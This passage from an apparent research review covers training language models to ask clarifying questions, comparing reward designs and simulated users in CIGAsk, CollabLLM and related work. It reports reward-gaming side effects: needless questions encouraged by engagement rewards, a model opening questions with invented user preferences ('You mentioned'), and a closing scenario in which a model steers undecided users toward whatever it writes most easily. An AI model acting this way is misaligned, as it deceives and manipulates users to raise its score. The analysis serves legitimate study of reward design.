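Only 16% of the requests in CIGAsk's main dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions had the same mix, then out of every 1,000 requests, the fully trained Qwen model would have asked for clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About 60% of its questions would have been needless, even though it lost points for each one. The same training worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

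The reward for information may be part of the reason. It can reach 0.6 for a single question, twice the penalty for asking about a clear request, although training rescales the two before combining them. When Li, Wu and Meng added this reward to the ambiguity bonus, the Qwen model's needless asking rose from 16.7% to 26.0%.

CollabLLM had a similar side effect. After training on coding tasks, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. CollabLLM's reward includes a judge's score for engagement, and a needless question can still make a conversation look engaging.

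A simulated user who knows too much can cause the same problem. In the study by Zhang, Knox and Choi, asking improved Llama 3's answers even to unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers take this to mean that clarification helps in general, but their simulated users knew the correct answer. Replies that contained the answer were discarded, but a reply could still hint at it. A real person who asks when a film came out can't hint at the date. CIGAsk guards against such hints by telling the simulated user that it doesn't know the answer and must not mention any figures.

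Simulated users can also hide bad questions by going along with false premises. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model, trained by reinforcement learning, that began every question with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never stated. The simulated user went along with this, whereas a real user would probably have objected immediately. In the example conversation, four of the model's five questions got uninformative replies, and the model never identified what the user cared about.

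Simulated users don't have to be endlessly patient, however. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model with users who might stop answering at any point. They started with detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could ask questions before writing its own description for an image generator. Its reward was

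u = total weight of the hidden details it recovered ÷ total weight of all the hidden details.

Suppose a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast, and the hidden details are the wood of the table (weight 0.9), the food (0.5) and the time of day (0.4). A model that recovers only the wood earns a reward of 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 0.5. If the user might leave after one question, the model's best first question is about the wood.

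This reward depends on the details in the final description, so a question that recovers none doesn't increase it. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. So training a model to ask doesn't have to make it ask more. The participants had a picture to match, though, so they had a clearer idea of what they wanted than many people who ask for a toast.

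### Credit for what a draft reveals

Under most of these rewards, a draft earns no credit for what the user's reaction to it reveals, because the conversation ends when the model answers. In CIGAsk, for example, the model may ask up to three questions, but it can't show a first attempt and learn from the user's response. This training therefore compares asking questions with giving a final answer, not with offering a draft that the user can correct.

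CollabLLM's reward can credit such a draft because the simulated conversation continues after it. In the programming example, the user corrected the draft's wrong assumptions, but the final code still failed, so the draft earned little reward for drawing out the correction. A model that was better at repairing its drafts would earn more by drafting, so the best strategy under this reward depends partly on how well the model repairs them.

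DiscoverLLM, by Kim and colleagues, goes furthest in rewarding examples, since the assistant receives the same reward for uncovering a user's wish with an example as with a question. But the reward can be only as accurate as the researchers' assumptions about how people react.

Li, Wu and Meng also describe InfoPO, a 2026 method that rewards a turn according to how much the user's feedback changes what the model is likely to do next, though a large change isn't always an improvement. In principle, that feedback could be a complaint about a joke as well as an answer to a question.

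CIGAsk's formula could be adapted to drafts by comparing the probability of the right toast with and without the user's reaction. If the complaint about the bread raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the draft would receive the same reward as the question about the period did. On its own, this formula would reward bad drafts, because a toast with three mistakes might prompt three informative corrections, while one that the user accepted immediately would prompt none. The reward would also have to include credit for the finished toast and a penalty for the user's time, which CollabLLM's reward approximates by counting words.

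Undecided users are a harder case, because the formula requires the right toast to be specified in advance. Someone with no view on tone might read a light-hearted draft and then decide they want a light-hearted toast. The draft may have revealed that preference or created it. A reward based on what the user finally approves would be the same either way, so a model could raise its score by steering people towards whatever it writes most easily.
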